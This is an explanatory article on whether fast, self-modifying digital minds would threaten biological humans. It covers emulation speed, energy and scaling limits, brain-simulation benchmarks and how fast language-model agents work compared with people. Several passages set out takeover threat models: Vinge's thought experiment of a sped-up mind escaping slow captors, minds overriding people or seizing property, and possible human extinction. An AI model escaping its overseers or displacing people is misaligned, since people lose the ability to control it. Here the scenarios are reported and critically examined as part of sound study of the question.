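# Whether fast, self-modifying digital minds would threaten biological humans

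## The argument and the terms it uses

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether it is a copy of a human brain or an artificial system not copied from one. Its speed depends on its hardware, so it might think many times faster than a person does. Because it consists of data, it might also be able to rewrite parts of itself. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that such minds would surpass biological humans, and some thought humans might not survive. Critics answer that speed would be much less of an advantage than these writers assume, or that law and ownership would protect people who think more slowly.

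Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the best-known illustrations of such speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that a copied brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

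The speedup factor, s, is the number of seconds of thinking that a digital mind does while a person does one. Subjective time, which is time measured in the mind's own thinking, equals clock time multiplied by s.

| Clock time | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One hour | 10 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| One eight-hour working day | 3.3 days | 333 days | 913 years |
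| *Clock time needed for one subjective year* | *36.5 days* | *8.8 hours* | *32 seconds* |

Bostrom's figure of a millennium is about right if the mind thinks without a break. In human working years of 2,000 hours each, the same day amounts to about 4,000 years. Writing a thesis in an afternoon is also plausible if it requires only reading and thinking, since four hours at ten thousand times human speed amounts to 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years. A thesis that requires a two-week experiment would still take at least two weeks, however fast the mind thinks.

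His most vivid example is less accurate. A friend drops a teacup, and a mind running at ten thousand times human speed watches it sink towards the carpet for "several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. An object dropped from a height h lands in √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A one-metre drop takes 0.45 seconds, which gives the mind about 75 minutes. For the fall to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres, or the mind would have to run about 24,000 times faster than a person. The roboticist Moravec (1989) had already told a similar story in *After Life*, about a mind running a thousand times faster than a person, which would have time to research whether to catch a dropped object. That mind would have seven and a half minutes on the same one-metre drop. Neither slip damages the argument,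 but it is easy to exaggerate the effects of large speedups without doing the multiplication.

### Kinds of mind and kinds of speed

A whole brain emulation (or "emulation") is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Other writers call it an "upload" or an "em". In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) described how one might be made. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, respond to their inputs. They would then take a brain apart, record the state of every unit and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the emulation should behave as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how the brain produces its behaviour. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new computer language, which a programmer can do without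 knowing what the program is for.

He also considered what body might suit a fast emulation. His estimate relied on assumptions about the brain's computing needs and on nanomechanical computers that nobody had built. Under those assumptions, a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than a human brain and move at a matching pace. It would use about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air.

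An artificial mind, by contrast, is one that people design or train without copying it from any brain. The argument concerns machines with enough general intelligence to replace people in every kind of intellectual work. This excludes narrow AI, of which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as a standard example, since it beat people at chess but could do nothing else. The argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open both how it works and whether it has experiences.

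An emulation begins with a human being's memories, attachments and ambitions, while an artificial mind begins with whatever aims its makers' methods happened to produce. They also differ in how easily they could carry out self-modification, which means changing one's own hardware, code, parameters or successors. Moravec's transferred human first edits out the early onset of boredom, because a thousandfold speedup might otherwise be unbearable, and then enlarges their memory. But Moravec assumed that the surgeon who made the copy thoroughly understood the brain's architecture. Hanson's emulations are made by people who lack that understanding, so an emulation could be easy to speed up and duplicate but very hard to improve.

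Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have condensed his definitions into short reference entries. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent, a difference usually compared to the gap between people and other animals. The entry *Collective superintelligence* describes a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Today's companies and universities do not count, and Bostrom had already excluded them in 1998, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

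Engineers distinguish latency, the time one chain of steps takes from start to finish, from throughput, the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. Copying a digital mind raises throughput but leaves latency unchanged, just as a bakery that goes from one oven to ten bakes ten times as many loaves an hour while each loaf still takes forty minutes. Raising the mind's speedup factor shortens latency and also raises throughput, as if each loaf baked in four minutes.

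*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, makes the same point using people. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The post's author infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. The author doubts that a group's more varied knowledge is a real exception, because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. So "this system does the work of a thousand people" describes throughput and doesn't by itself give a value for s.

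### Where the argument came from

The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but allowed that the human race might become redundant. He expected computers to gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, yet thought the machine would probably still have to do an enormous amount of work in parallel. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, combined speed with self-modification by describing a person moved into a computer who turns a control marked "speed" up a thousandfold and can then examine, alter and copy their own program. He offered this as a way for people to keep up with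 machines that would otherwise overtake them. Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, suggested that a brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than ordinary people. The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is merely fast, from a "strong" kind whose advantage goes beyond speed. In 1994 Hanson considered how cheap copies would affect wages. Bostrom's 2014 book brought these ideas together and gave the subject most of its present vocabulary.

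### Five premises

Put in order, the case that such minds would threaten people runs as follows.

1. Digital minds could run many times faster than people.
2. Speed brings ability in the matters that decide who holds power.
3. Such minds could improve themselves, and the gains would compound.
4. They would have reasons, or be under pressure, to displace or override people.
5. People could not respond in time.

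This is a reconstruction, and the writers above do not all accept every step. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk, breaks the wider case for machine superintelligence into a related list of premises. One is that any artificial intelligence, emulated or written from scratch, would operate on the time scale of electronics (microseconds) rather than of human brains (hours). But a mind made of fast components is not necessarily fast to the same degree. Moravec noted that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components in 1989 could already switch billions of times a second. That difference is real, but a machine may need many component steps to do what one neuron does in a single step, and each added step reduces its speed advantage.

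Even a very large speedup might not give a digital mind much power. Vinge, who took the danger very seriously, doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Wilks (2019) argued that a superintelligence needs good retrieval from a large memory, and that speed itself is hard to connect with any advance in intelligence, since enough parallel hardware can always increase it. But Wilks is describing throughput here. Adding parallel hardware doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so his objection doesn't settle what a mind with much lower latency could do. The argument's defenders still need to name the tasks where low latency would give an advantage.

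The self-improvement premise could partly answer the objection that speed is not intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that the three forms of superintelligence are directly suited to different tasks but could each eventually produce the others. A fast mind no cleverer than a good engineer might spend subjective centuries designing a cleverer one. If it succeeded, the objection would matter much less. But the objection still holds if progress in design depends on slow experiments, or on ideas that a merely fast mind would never have.

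A mind can be fast and able without wanting anything that belongs to other people, so the premise includes pressure as well as reasons. Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman mind would also make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so competition among its human makers would favour the more dangerous models. On this account, neither the makers nor the machines need to intend harm.

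Vinge also supplied the standard illustration of the claim that people could not respond in time. He asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with limited data access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out after some years of their own time. Five such years would last the captors about two minutes and forty seconds. According to Vinge, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler disagreed and held that people could confine such minds and safely use their results. The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner runs continuously and can escape by thinking alone. People who can pause the program, or who wait a week to read its output, are in a much better position than the captors Vinge describes.

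Because the premises form a chain, moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the five premises has a probability of 80 per cent, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). These figures are only illustrative, and some of the outcomes that people call a threat do not require the whole chain.

### What "threaten" can mean

The mildest of these outcomes is the loss of work and influence. Digital minds do most jobs better or more cheaply, wages fall, and human skills and opinions count for less, but people keep their property and legal protection. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects emulations to displace humans in most jobs once they become cheap. This outcome requires only that digital minds be capable and cheap to copy, not that they be hostile or improve themselves. Hanson argued in a 1994 paper that total wealth should rise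 in such a world, so everybody could end up better off by accepting emulations or, at worst, taxing them.

Losing property and rights is a different kind of harm from losing wages. A person without wages can live well on shares, land or a pension as long as somebody enforces the claim. People would lose those as well only if digital minds, or their owners, had both the power to break or rewrite the rules and some reason to do it. Vinge repeated Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide that they no longer need citizens.

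The subject is urgent because digital minds might kill people, and Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities. For that to happen, the minds would have to want people dead, or be indifferent enough to destroy what people need to live, and they would have to control enough of the physical world to do it before anyone stopped them. Losing work could lead to losing property and then to being killed, since people with neither wages nor enforceable rights would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power. But a good argument that fast minds would take most jobs does not show that they would also seize people's property, or that they would kill the owners if they did.

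## How fast an emulated brain could run

People who expect very fast digital minds usually begin by comparing the parts of brains and computers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the standard figures. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, transmit at up to about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster than that. These ratios compare individual parts, so neither gives the speedup factor of an emulation.

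A neuron's firing rate measures only how often it sends signals, not the work it does between them. Each neuron in the cortex continually combines inputs from thousands of synapses, and a processor has to calculate the result. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation required in their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The simplest common model of a firing neuron takes 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1,200. Both models treat the neuron as a single point. A model that divides the neuron's branches into separate compartments needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations.

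A 2-gigahertz processor that does one operation per cycle does two million operations per millisecond. It could simulate one neuron about 1,700 times faster than real time using the single-point Hodgkin–Huxley model. If the model divides the neuron into 1,000 compartments, the simulation runs only 1.7 times faster than real time, and with 10,000 compartments it runs six times slower. Real chips do many operations per cycle and a large computer contains thousands of chips, so an emulation could still run fast, but its speed would then depend on how well the work is divided among the chips.

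### Time steps and the size of the machine

Emulation programs usually advance in small steps of brain time, computing each neuron's new state from its previous state and the signals that have arrived. Extra hardware can divide the work within a step, but no step can begin until the one before it has finished, so latency limits the emulation's speed. If each step covers one millisecond of brain time, a computer running the emulation at s times biological speed has 1/s milliseconds to complete each step, including all communication between its parts. That is one microsecond at s = 1,000 and one nanosecond at s = 1,000,000. In one nanosecond, a 2-gigahertz processor has two cycles to update its neurons and pass on the results.

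Many models need shorter time steps. The roadmap assumes 1,000 steps per second for simple spiking neurons and 10,000 for more detailed ones, which makes the limits ten times tighter. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews years of attempts to speed up a test model with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and ordinary equipment reaches its limits long before s = 1,000. At s = 100, each step of that model has to finish in one microsecond. A message between two computers in a cluster takes about 5 microseconds on an older network and 0.5 on a modern one. On graphics processors (GPUs), launching tasks also takes time. GeNN, a popular program, launches four tasks at every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Those ten microseconds limit it to about ten times real time, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

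Sandberg and Bostrom found little to gain from skipping the steps in which nothing happens and jumping straight to the next spike. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the jumps would be about as short as the steps. The brain's own delays help more. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that separate parts of a simulation can run independently for as long as the shortest delay between one neuron's spike and its effect on another. The parts need to exchange spikes only once in that interval, even if each takes several smaller steps within it.

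Those delays also limit how large the machine can be. A signal at 120 metres per second crosses a brain 0.15 metres wide in 1.25 milliseconds. In an emulation running s times faster, the matching signal has to cross the machine in 1.25/s milliseconds. If w is the width of the brain, v the speed of its axons and c the speed of light, the machine's width L must satisfy

L ≤ w × (c/v) / s

which comes to 375 kilometres divided by s. The table gives the result at several speeds, along with the subjective time that a light signal would take to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away over the surface.

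| | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available for a 1-millisecond step | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond |
| Greatest width of the machine | 37.5 km | 375 m | 0.4 m |
| One-way delay to the far side of the Earth, in subjective time | 0.7 seconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |

The size limit is approximate. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit from 375 metres to 250. But most axons are much slower than 120 metres per second, and if the slower ones determine the required signal speed, the machine could be larger. The speed of light would therefore allow an emulation at s = 1,000 to fill a large building, although its network would have to be far faster than today's. At s = 1,000,000, the machine would have to be no larger than a microwave oven.

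Distance would also delay communication between fast minds. Two emulations at s = 1,000 could be at most 15 kilometres apart for a question and its answer to travel between them in a tenth of a second of subjective time. At s = 1,000,000, the limit would be 15 metres, and a reply from the other side of the world would take at least 37 subjective hours to arrive.

### Energy

How much computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's biology it has to copy, which nobody knows yet. The roadmap considers eleven levels of detail and multiplies the number of parts by the operations each one needs. To run a human brain in real time, it estimates about 10^18 operations a second if simple spiking neurons are enough, 10^22 if the emulation must follow the electrical state of every branch of every neuron, and 10^25 if it must also follow about a hundred chemicals in each compartment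 of a neuron.

The best AI chips do very roughly 10^12 low-precision operations per second per watt. This figure is generous for brain emulation because the chips reach it on the dense matrix arithmetic of neural networks, while brain simulations spend much of their time fetching scattered data from memory.

| What the emulation copies | Operations per second in real time | Power in real time | Power at s = 1,000 |
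|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 1 gigawatt |
| Electrical state of every branch | 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 10 terawatts |
| Chemistry inside each compartment | 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 10,000 terawatts |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is not quite enough power to run one emulation of the least demanding kind at a thousand times human speed. The middle case would need more than ten such data centres to run at human speed, and the most demanding would need about three times the world's average electricity output.

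Even the row with the lowest computing requirement may be an underestimate. The roadmap's entries for the spiking model are 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 operations a second rather than 10^18. Measurements on real hardware also suggest a higher figure. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 billionths of a joule for each synaptic event, meaning one spike delivered to one target neuron. If 10^15 connections each carry one spike a second, an emulation would draw 13 megawatts in real time and 13 gigawatts at s = 1,000. Senk and colleagues estimate that the best machines use five to six orders of magnitude more energy per synaptic event than a biological brain does.

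The roadmap describes a simplified neuron model that reproduces more of the known firing patterns than the Hodgkin–Huxley model does, using 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200. If the brain's thinking does not depend on the details that such a model omits, emulations could need far less computation than the middle row implies. But the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted expected an emulation to need about the level of detail in that row.

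Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because neurons work in parallel and an emulation can run faster if each processor handles fewer of them. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical. Sandberg (2014) makes the same assumption about cost in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. If they are right, a subjective year costs the same at any speed in that range. In the cheapest case it takes 8,760 megawatt-hours, or nearly $900,000 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, whether the year lasts twelve months or nine hours of real time. An owner with enough hardware available at once would then have little reason to run an emulation slowly.

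Power use cannot keep rising in proportion to speed up to a millionfold speedup. At that speed, the emulation that needs the least power would draw a terawatt, and the size limit would confine it to a box 0.4 metres wide. Each square metre of the box's surface would have to emit about 1.2 terawatts of heat, nearly 20,000 times as much as the surface of the Sun. To run the same box on one megawatt, engineers would need chips a million times more efficient than those assumed here. Each operation would then use only enough energy to erase about 350 bits at the theoretical minimum, known as the Landauer limit. Computers can get below that limit only with reversible operations, which do not erase information, and nobody has built a large reversible computer.

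Hanson's 7-millimetre body also depends on hardware that nobody has built. The body is so small because a limb 260 times shorter than a person's can complete its swing in 1/260 of the time if its tip moves equally fast. Using the roadmap's lowest estimate of the computing required and the chips assumed above, a brain running at 260 times human speed would need 260 megawatts, about 16 million times the power that Hanson allowed for the whole creature.

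An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, either real or simulated, and simulated ones have to keep pace with it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a convincing virtual environment in real time would take several hundred trillion operations a second. That is well under a thousandth of even their lowest estimate for the brain, so it would hardly affect the total.

### Simulations so far

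The usual test of speed is a model of the cortical microcircuit, the tissue beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons are of the simplest spiking kind, and the synapses have fixed strengths. When researchers first compared machines on it in 2018, SpiNNaker, a computer designed at Manchester for brain models, ran it 20 times slower than real time. A year later, better software brought the same type of machine up to real time. By 2023, neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips, had run the model at 20 times real-time speed.

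Schöfmann and colleagues set the current record of 22.7 times real time in 2026, using four Graphcore processors. These processors were designed for machine learning and have fast memory next to each core. The table lists these results alongside larger simulations.

| Machine | Neurons simulated | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS analogue wafer | A reduced version of the microcircuit | 10,000 times faster than real time |
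| Four Graphcore processors, 2026 | 77,000 | 22.7 times faster |
| Cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips, 2023 | 77,000 | 20 times faster |
| One GPU, 2023 | 77,000 | 3.7 times faster |
| Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | About 9 million | About 32 times slower |
| About 14,000 GPUs, 2024 | 86 billion | About 120 times slower |

The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, and Japan's University of Electro-Communications ran the largest detailed simulation of an animal's cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 26 billion synapses. The 2024 run had as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and their wiring was not copied from any particular person. The designers of both simulations were aiming for scale rather than maximum speed. Still, every simulation that has run faster than real time covered a tiny piece of tissue.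 The microcircuit has about one-millionth of the neurons in a human brain.

The latest benchmark conflicts with Hanson's rule about cost. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled their hardware from four processors to eight, the best speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. The model needs so little computation that moving spikes between processors takes longer than updating the neurons, and adding processors increases the traffic. A whole brain would give each processor much more to compute, so adding hardware should keep increasing speed for longer before communication becomes the bottleneck. Still, the result shows that doubling the spending on hardware can reduce speed, and that speed can stop rising well below s = 100.

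Senk and colleagues are more hopeful about machines designed for the purpose. The speed of conventional chips on this benchmark rises roughly with the square of the factor by which their components shrink. If SpiNNaker and the reconfigurable chips follow the same trend from their current speeds, a hundred times real time looks plausible, provided communication between chips also improves. Researchers in the field are aiming for this speed because they want to watch simulations of learning that takes hours or days in an animal.

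BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, avoids the time-step problem. Each of its analogue circuits physically behaves like a neuron rather than calculating what one would do, and its voltages rise and fall 10,000 times faster than in living cells. This is the best existing evidence that brain-like hardware can run at very high speed. But its capacity is limited, since each neuron circuit on the newer BrainScaleS-2 chip accepts 256 synapses, while neurons in the microcircuit model have about 3,900 each. The full model would need more than 2,000 of these chips, and a human brain's 10^15 synapses would need more than seven billion. Senk and colleagues give a figure of 12 billionths of a joule per synaptic event for BrainScaleS. At that rate, a human brain running 10,000 times faster than life would draw about 120 gigawatts.

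Speed is not yet the main concern in emulating whole animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that span the fruit fly's entire brain of about 140,000 neurons and correctly predict how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming. A single GPU can hold a model of that size. Models of the nematode worm *C. elegans* that include its body and surroundings reproduce basic movements. No model of any species scores well on all ten of the report's measures, which include learning and the accuracy of the wiring.

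### What a human emulation still needs

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them because the same internal causes produce them. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked for a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. By this standard, all human-scale runs so far are simulations.

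To emulate a particular person, researchers would first need a map of that person's brain down to individual synapses. Complete maps exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest dense map covers a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression.

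The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human checking of the traced neurons would add $7–21 billion. By the time of the 2025 report, better AI tracing had reduced the cost of checking to about that of imaging. The cost per neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, so the price would have to fall roughly another thousandfold before even a very rich government could consider it.

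A wiring diagram does not show how the neurons behave. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, and researchers cannot yet reliably infer the chemistry from the shape. They also cannot fill this gap by recording the neurons directly. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike distinguished. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals, because the brain has to stay alive during the recording. They plan to learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, and then apply the rules to larger brains that researchers can map but not fully record.

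The fast benchmark runs leave out learning, the omission that matters most for a fast mind. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that an emulation whose synapses could not change would probably be "a severely confused mind", unable to form lasting memories. Such a mind would gain nothing from a thousand subjective years. Senk and colleagues expect slow processes, such as long-term changes in synapses, to increase the computation that any model needs. Most models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

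The computer needed to emulate a human brain is closer to being available than the data, but it would still have to be very large. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing. They estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would occupy between 1.3 and 2.6 million gigabytes, which is the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the best GPUs of 2025. This requirement is the same at any speed, so even a real-time emulation would have to run on thousands of chips, all exchanging spikes within every time step.

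In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of a zebrafish or fruit-fly brain were probably three to eight years away. It put a human emulation a few decades away, requiring something like an entire data centre. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, so a large increase in funding could shorten the wait considerably.

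Sandberg made the most explicit forecast of when human emulation will arrive in 2014. He assumed that it would need enough computing power, a budget to pay for it, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He gave each a range of possible dates or sizes, then had a computer draw 100,000 random combinations. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives at all, the median date is 2064, and the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent reach it before 2040. Older data on computer prices moved the median to 2059 and raised the chance before 2040 to 10 per cent. Sandberg said that the inputs were largely his own guesses, so the dates are weak evidence about when emulation will arrive.

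Sandberg's model implies that the speed of the first emulations depends on whether computing power, neuroscience or scanning arrives last. Computing power comes last in 56 per cent of his scenarios. The first project then spends its whole budget to run one emulation in real time, and faster ones have to wait for cheaper hardware. Neuroscience comes last in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In those cases, computers may already be far more powerful than a single emulation needs (a hardware overhang), so the same money could run many copies or one very fast mind. In the top quarter of his results, a million dollars would run at least several billion emulations, though he was unsure how seriously to take such extreme results. Even hardware that could run a billion copies could not run one mind a billion times faster, because each millisecond step would have to finish in a trillionth of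 a second, and light travels only 0.3 millimetres in that time.

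## How fast present AI systems work compared with people

Nobody can yet time an emulated person, but we can time the artificial systems that already do office work. The most capable are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the model converts the text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights, the values learned in training. The model then adds the new token to the text and begins again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must write them in order however much hardware it has, just as an emulation must run its time steps in order.

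Many models also write out pages of reasoning in tokens before they answer. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a compiler. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. The time an agent needs for a task therefore depends on how many tokens it writes, how fast it writes them and how long its tools take.

### How fast one chain can go

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated the shortest time in which a group of chips can produce one token. The chips have to read all the model's weights from memory, and adding chips shortens this step because each one reads a smaller share. But the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and that takes longer as their number grows. In a simple version of his model, the time per token on N chips is

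T = W/N + 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1)

where W is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer, and h is the delay of one message between neighbouring chips.

One of Erdil's examples is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. The weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so W, the time one chip takes to read all the weights, is about 42 milliseconds. The table assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per message.

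| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at 234 tokens per second, on 26 chips. A hundred chips would be slower, for the same reason that the brain simulation on Graphcore processors slowed down when researchers doubled the hardware.

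Erdil's full model also accounts for the time chips need to start each operation and the limited capacity of the links between them. It gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for the same Llama model with its weights compressed to one byte each. The maximum is 132 and 105 for Nvidia's two previous generations of chips, so two generations raised the top speed by only 45 per cent. Among models that use all their weights for every token, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of model size, so a model ten times larger takes about three times as long.

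Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. If the large model accepts 80 per cent of the drafted tokens, the time per token can fall by half, and the text has the same statistical properties as text generated by the large model alone.

Serving more people is much easier than serving one person faster, because once a chip has read a weight, it can apply it to many conversations before reading the next. In one of Erdil's efficient arrangements, seven chips handle 136 requests at once and produce 107 tokens per second for each request, or about 14,500 tokens per second in total, at 27 cents per million tokens.

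### Output speeds in 2026

The fastest services use chips designed to avoid most of these delays. The chip company Cerebras (2026) makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 cores. A large model is split by layer across several wafers, and only intermediate results travel between them. In August 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as its most intelligent model, running on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* gives this as up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

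VentureBeat reported that in May Cerebras reached 981 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The figure comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to Digital Today, it was 23 times the median speed among services offering the model, which puts the median at about 43 tokens per second.

People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, read it silently at about 240 and type at about 40. The table compares the models' output with those rates.

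| Service | Words per minute | Compared with speech | Compared with reading | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 2,400 | 16 times | 10 times | 60 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 34,000 | 225 times | 140 times | 840 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 44,000 | 290 times | 180 times | 1,100 times |

Models take in text faster than they write it, because all the words of a document are available at once and the chips can process them in parallel. In another of the Artificial Analysis tests, Cerebras needed 5.6 seconds to process 10,000 tokens of input and write a 500-token reply. A person would need about 31 minutes, more than 300 times as long, just to read the input. But the official service from Kimi's developer took 163.7 seconds for the same job, so it was only about 11 times as fast as the human reader.

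### Why tokens per second is a poor measure of thought

A novelist who writes a thousand words in an eight-hour day averages about two words a minute, but this does not measure how fast the novelist thinks, because most of the thinking never reaches the page. A language model's tokens per second are just as hard to interpret, because a token does not stand for any fixed amount of thought. Erdil's simple formula allows 966 tokens per second for the smallest Llama 3 model and 56 for GPT-4, yet GPT-4 can solve much harder problems.

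Models also differ in how many tokens they use to solve a problem. Suppose a question takes a person ten minutes and a model 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At 54 tokens per second, the model takes just over six minutes, which is about 1.6 times as fast as the person. At 750 tokens per second, it takes 27 seconds, or about 22 times as fast. A model that needed only 2,000 tokens would take a tenth of the time on the same hardware.

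When an agent writes faster, the rest of its work does not speed up to match. Cerebras compared its version of GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's standard service on whole tasks, with results of equal quality. The Cerebras version finished 5.6 times sooner on legal, financial and engineering documents from the GDPval test, and 6.9 times sooner on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, as advertised, everything other than writing had taken up about 12 per cent of the original time on the documents and 8 per cent on the exam. Cerebras was measuring its own product, but it had no obvious reason to report gains smaller than the one it advertised.

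### Timing agents and people

The broadest comparison comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives agents the same tasks. It reports that agents are typically "several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". The agents look fewer things up and take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise it. METR does not publish exact times for the agents because the times vary greatly depending on which company runs the model and how testers set it up.

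This comparison probably overstates the agents' speed advantage. METR's professionals lack the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. METR's statement also covers only successful attempts. An agent that works five times faster than a person but succeeds on half its attempts would need two attempts on average, which reduces its advantage to 2.5 times, before counting the time needed to check the results. On some tasks, retrying does not help. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third.

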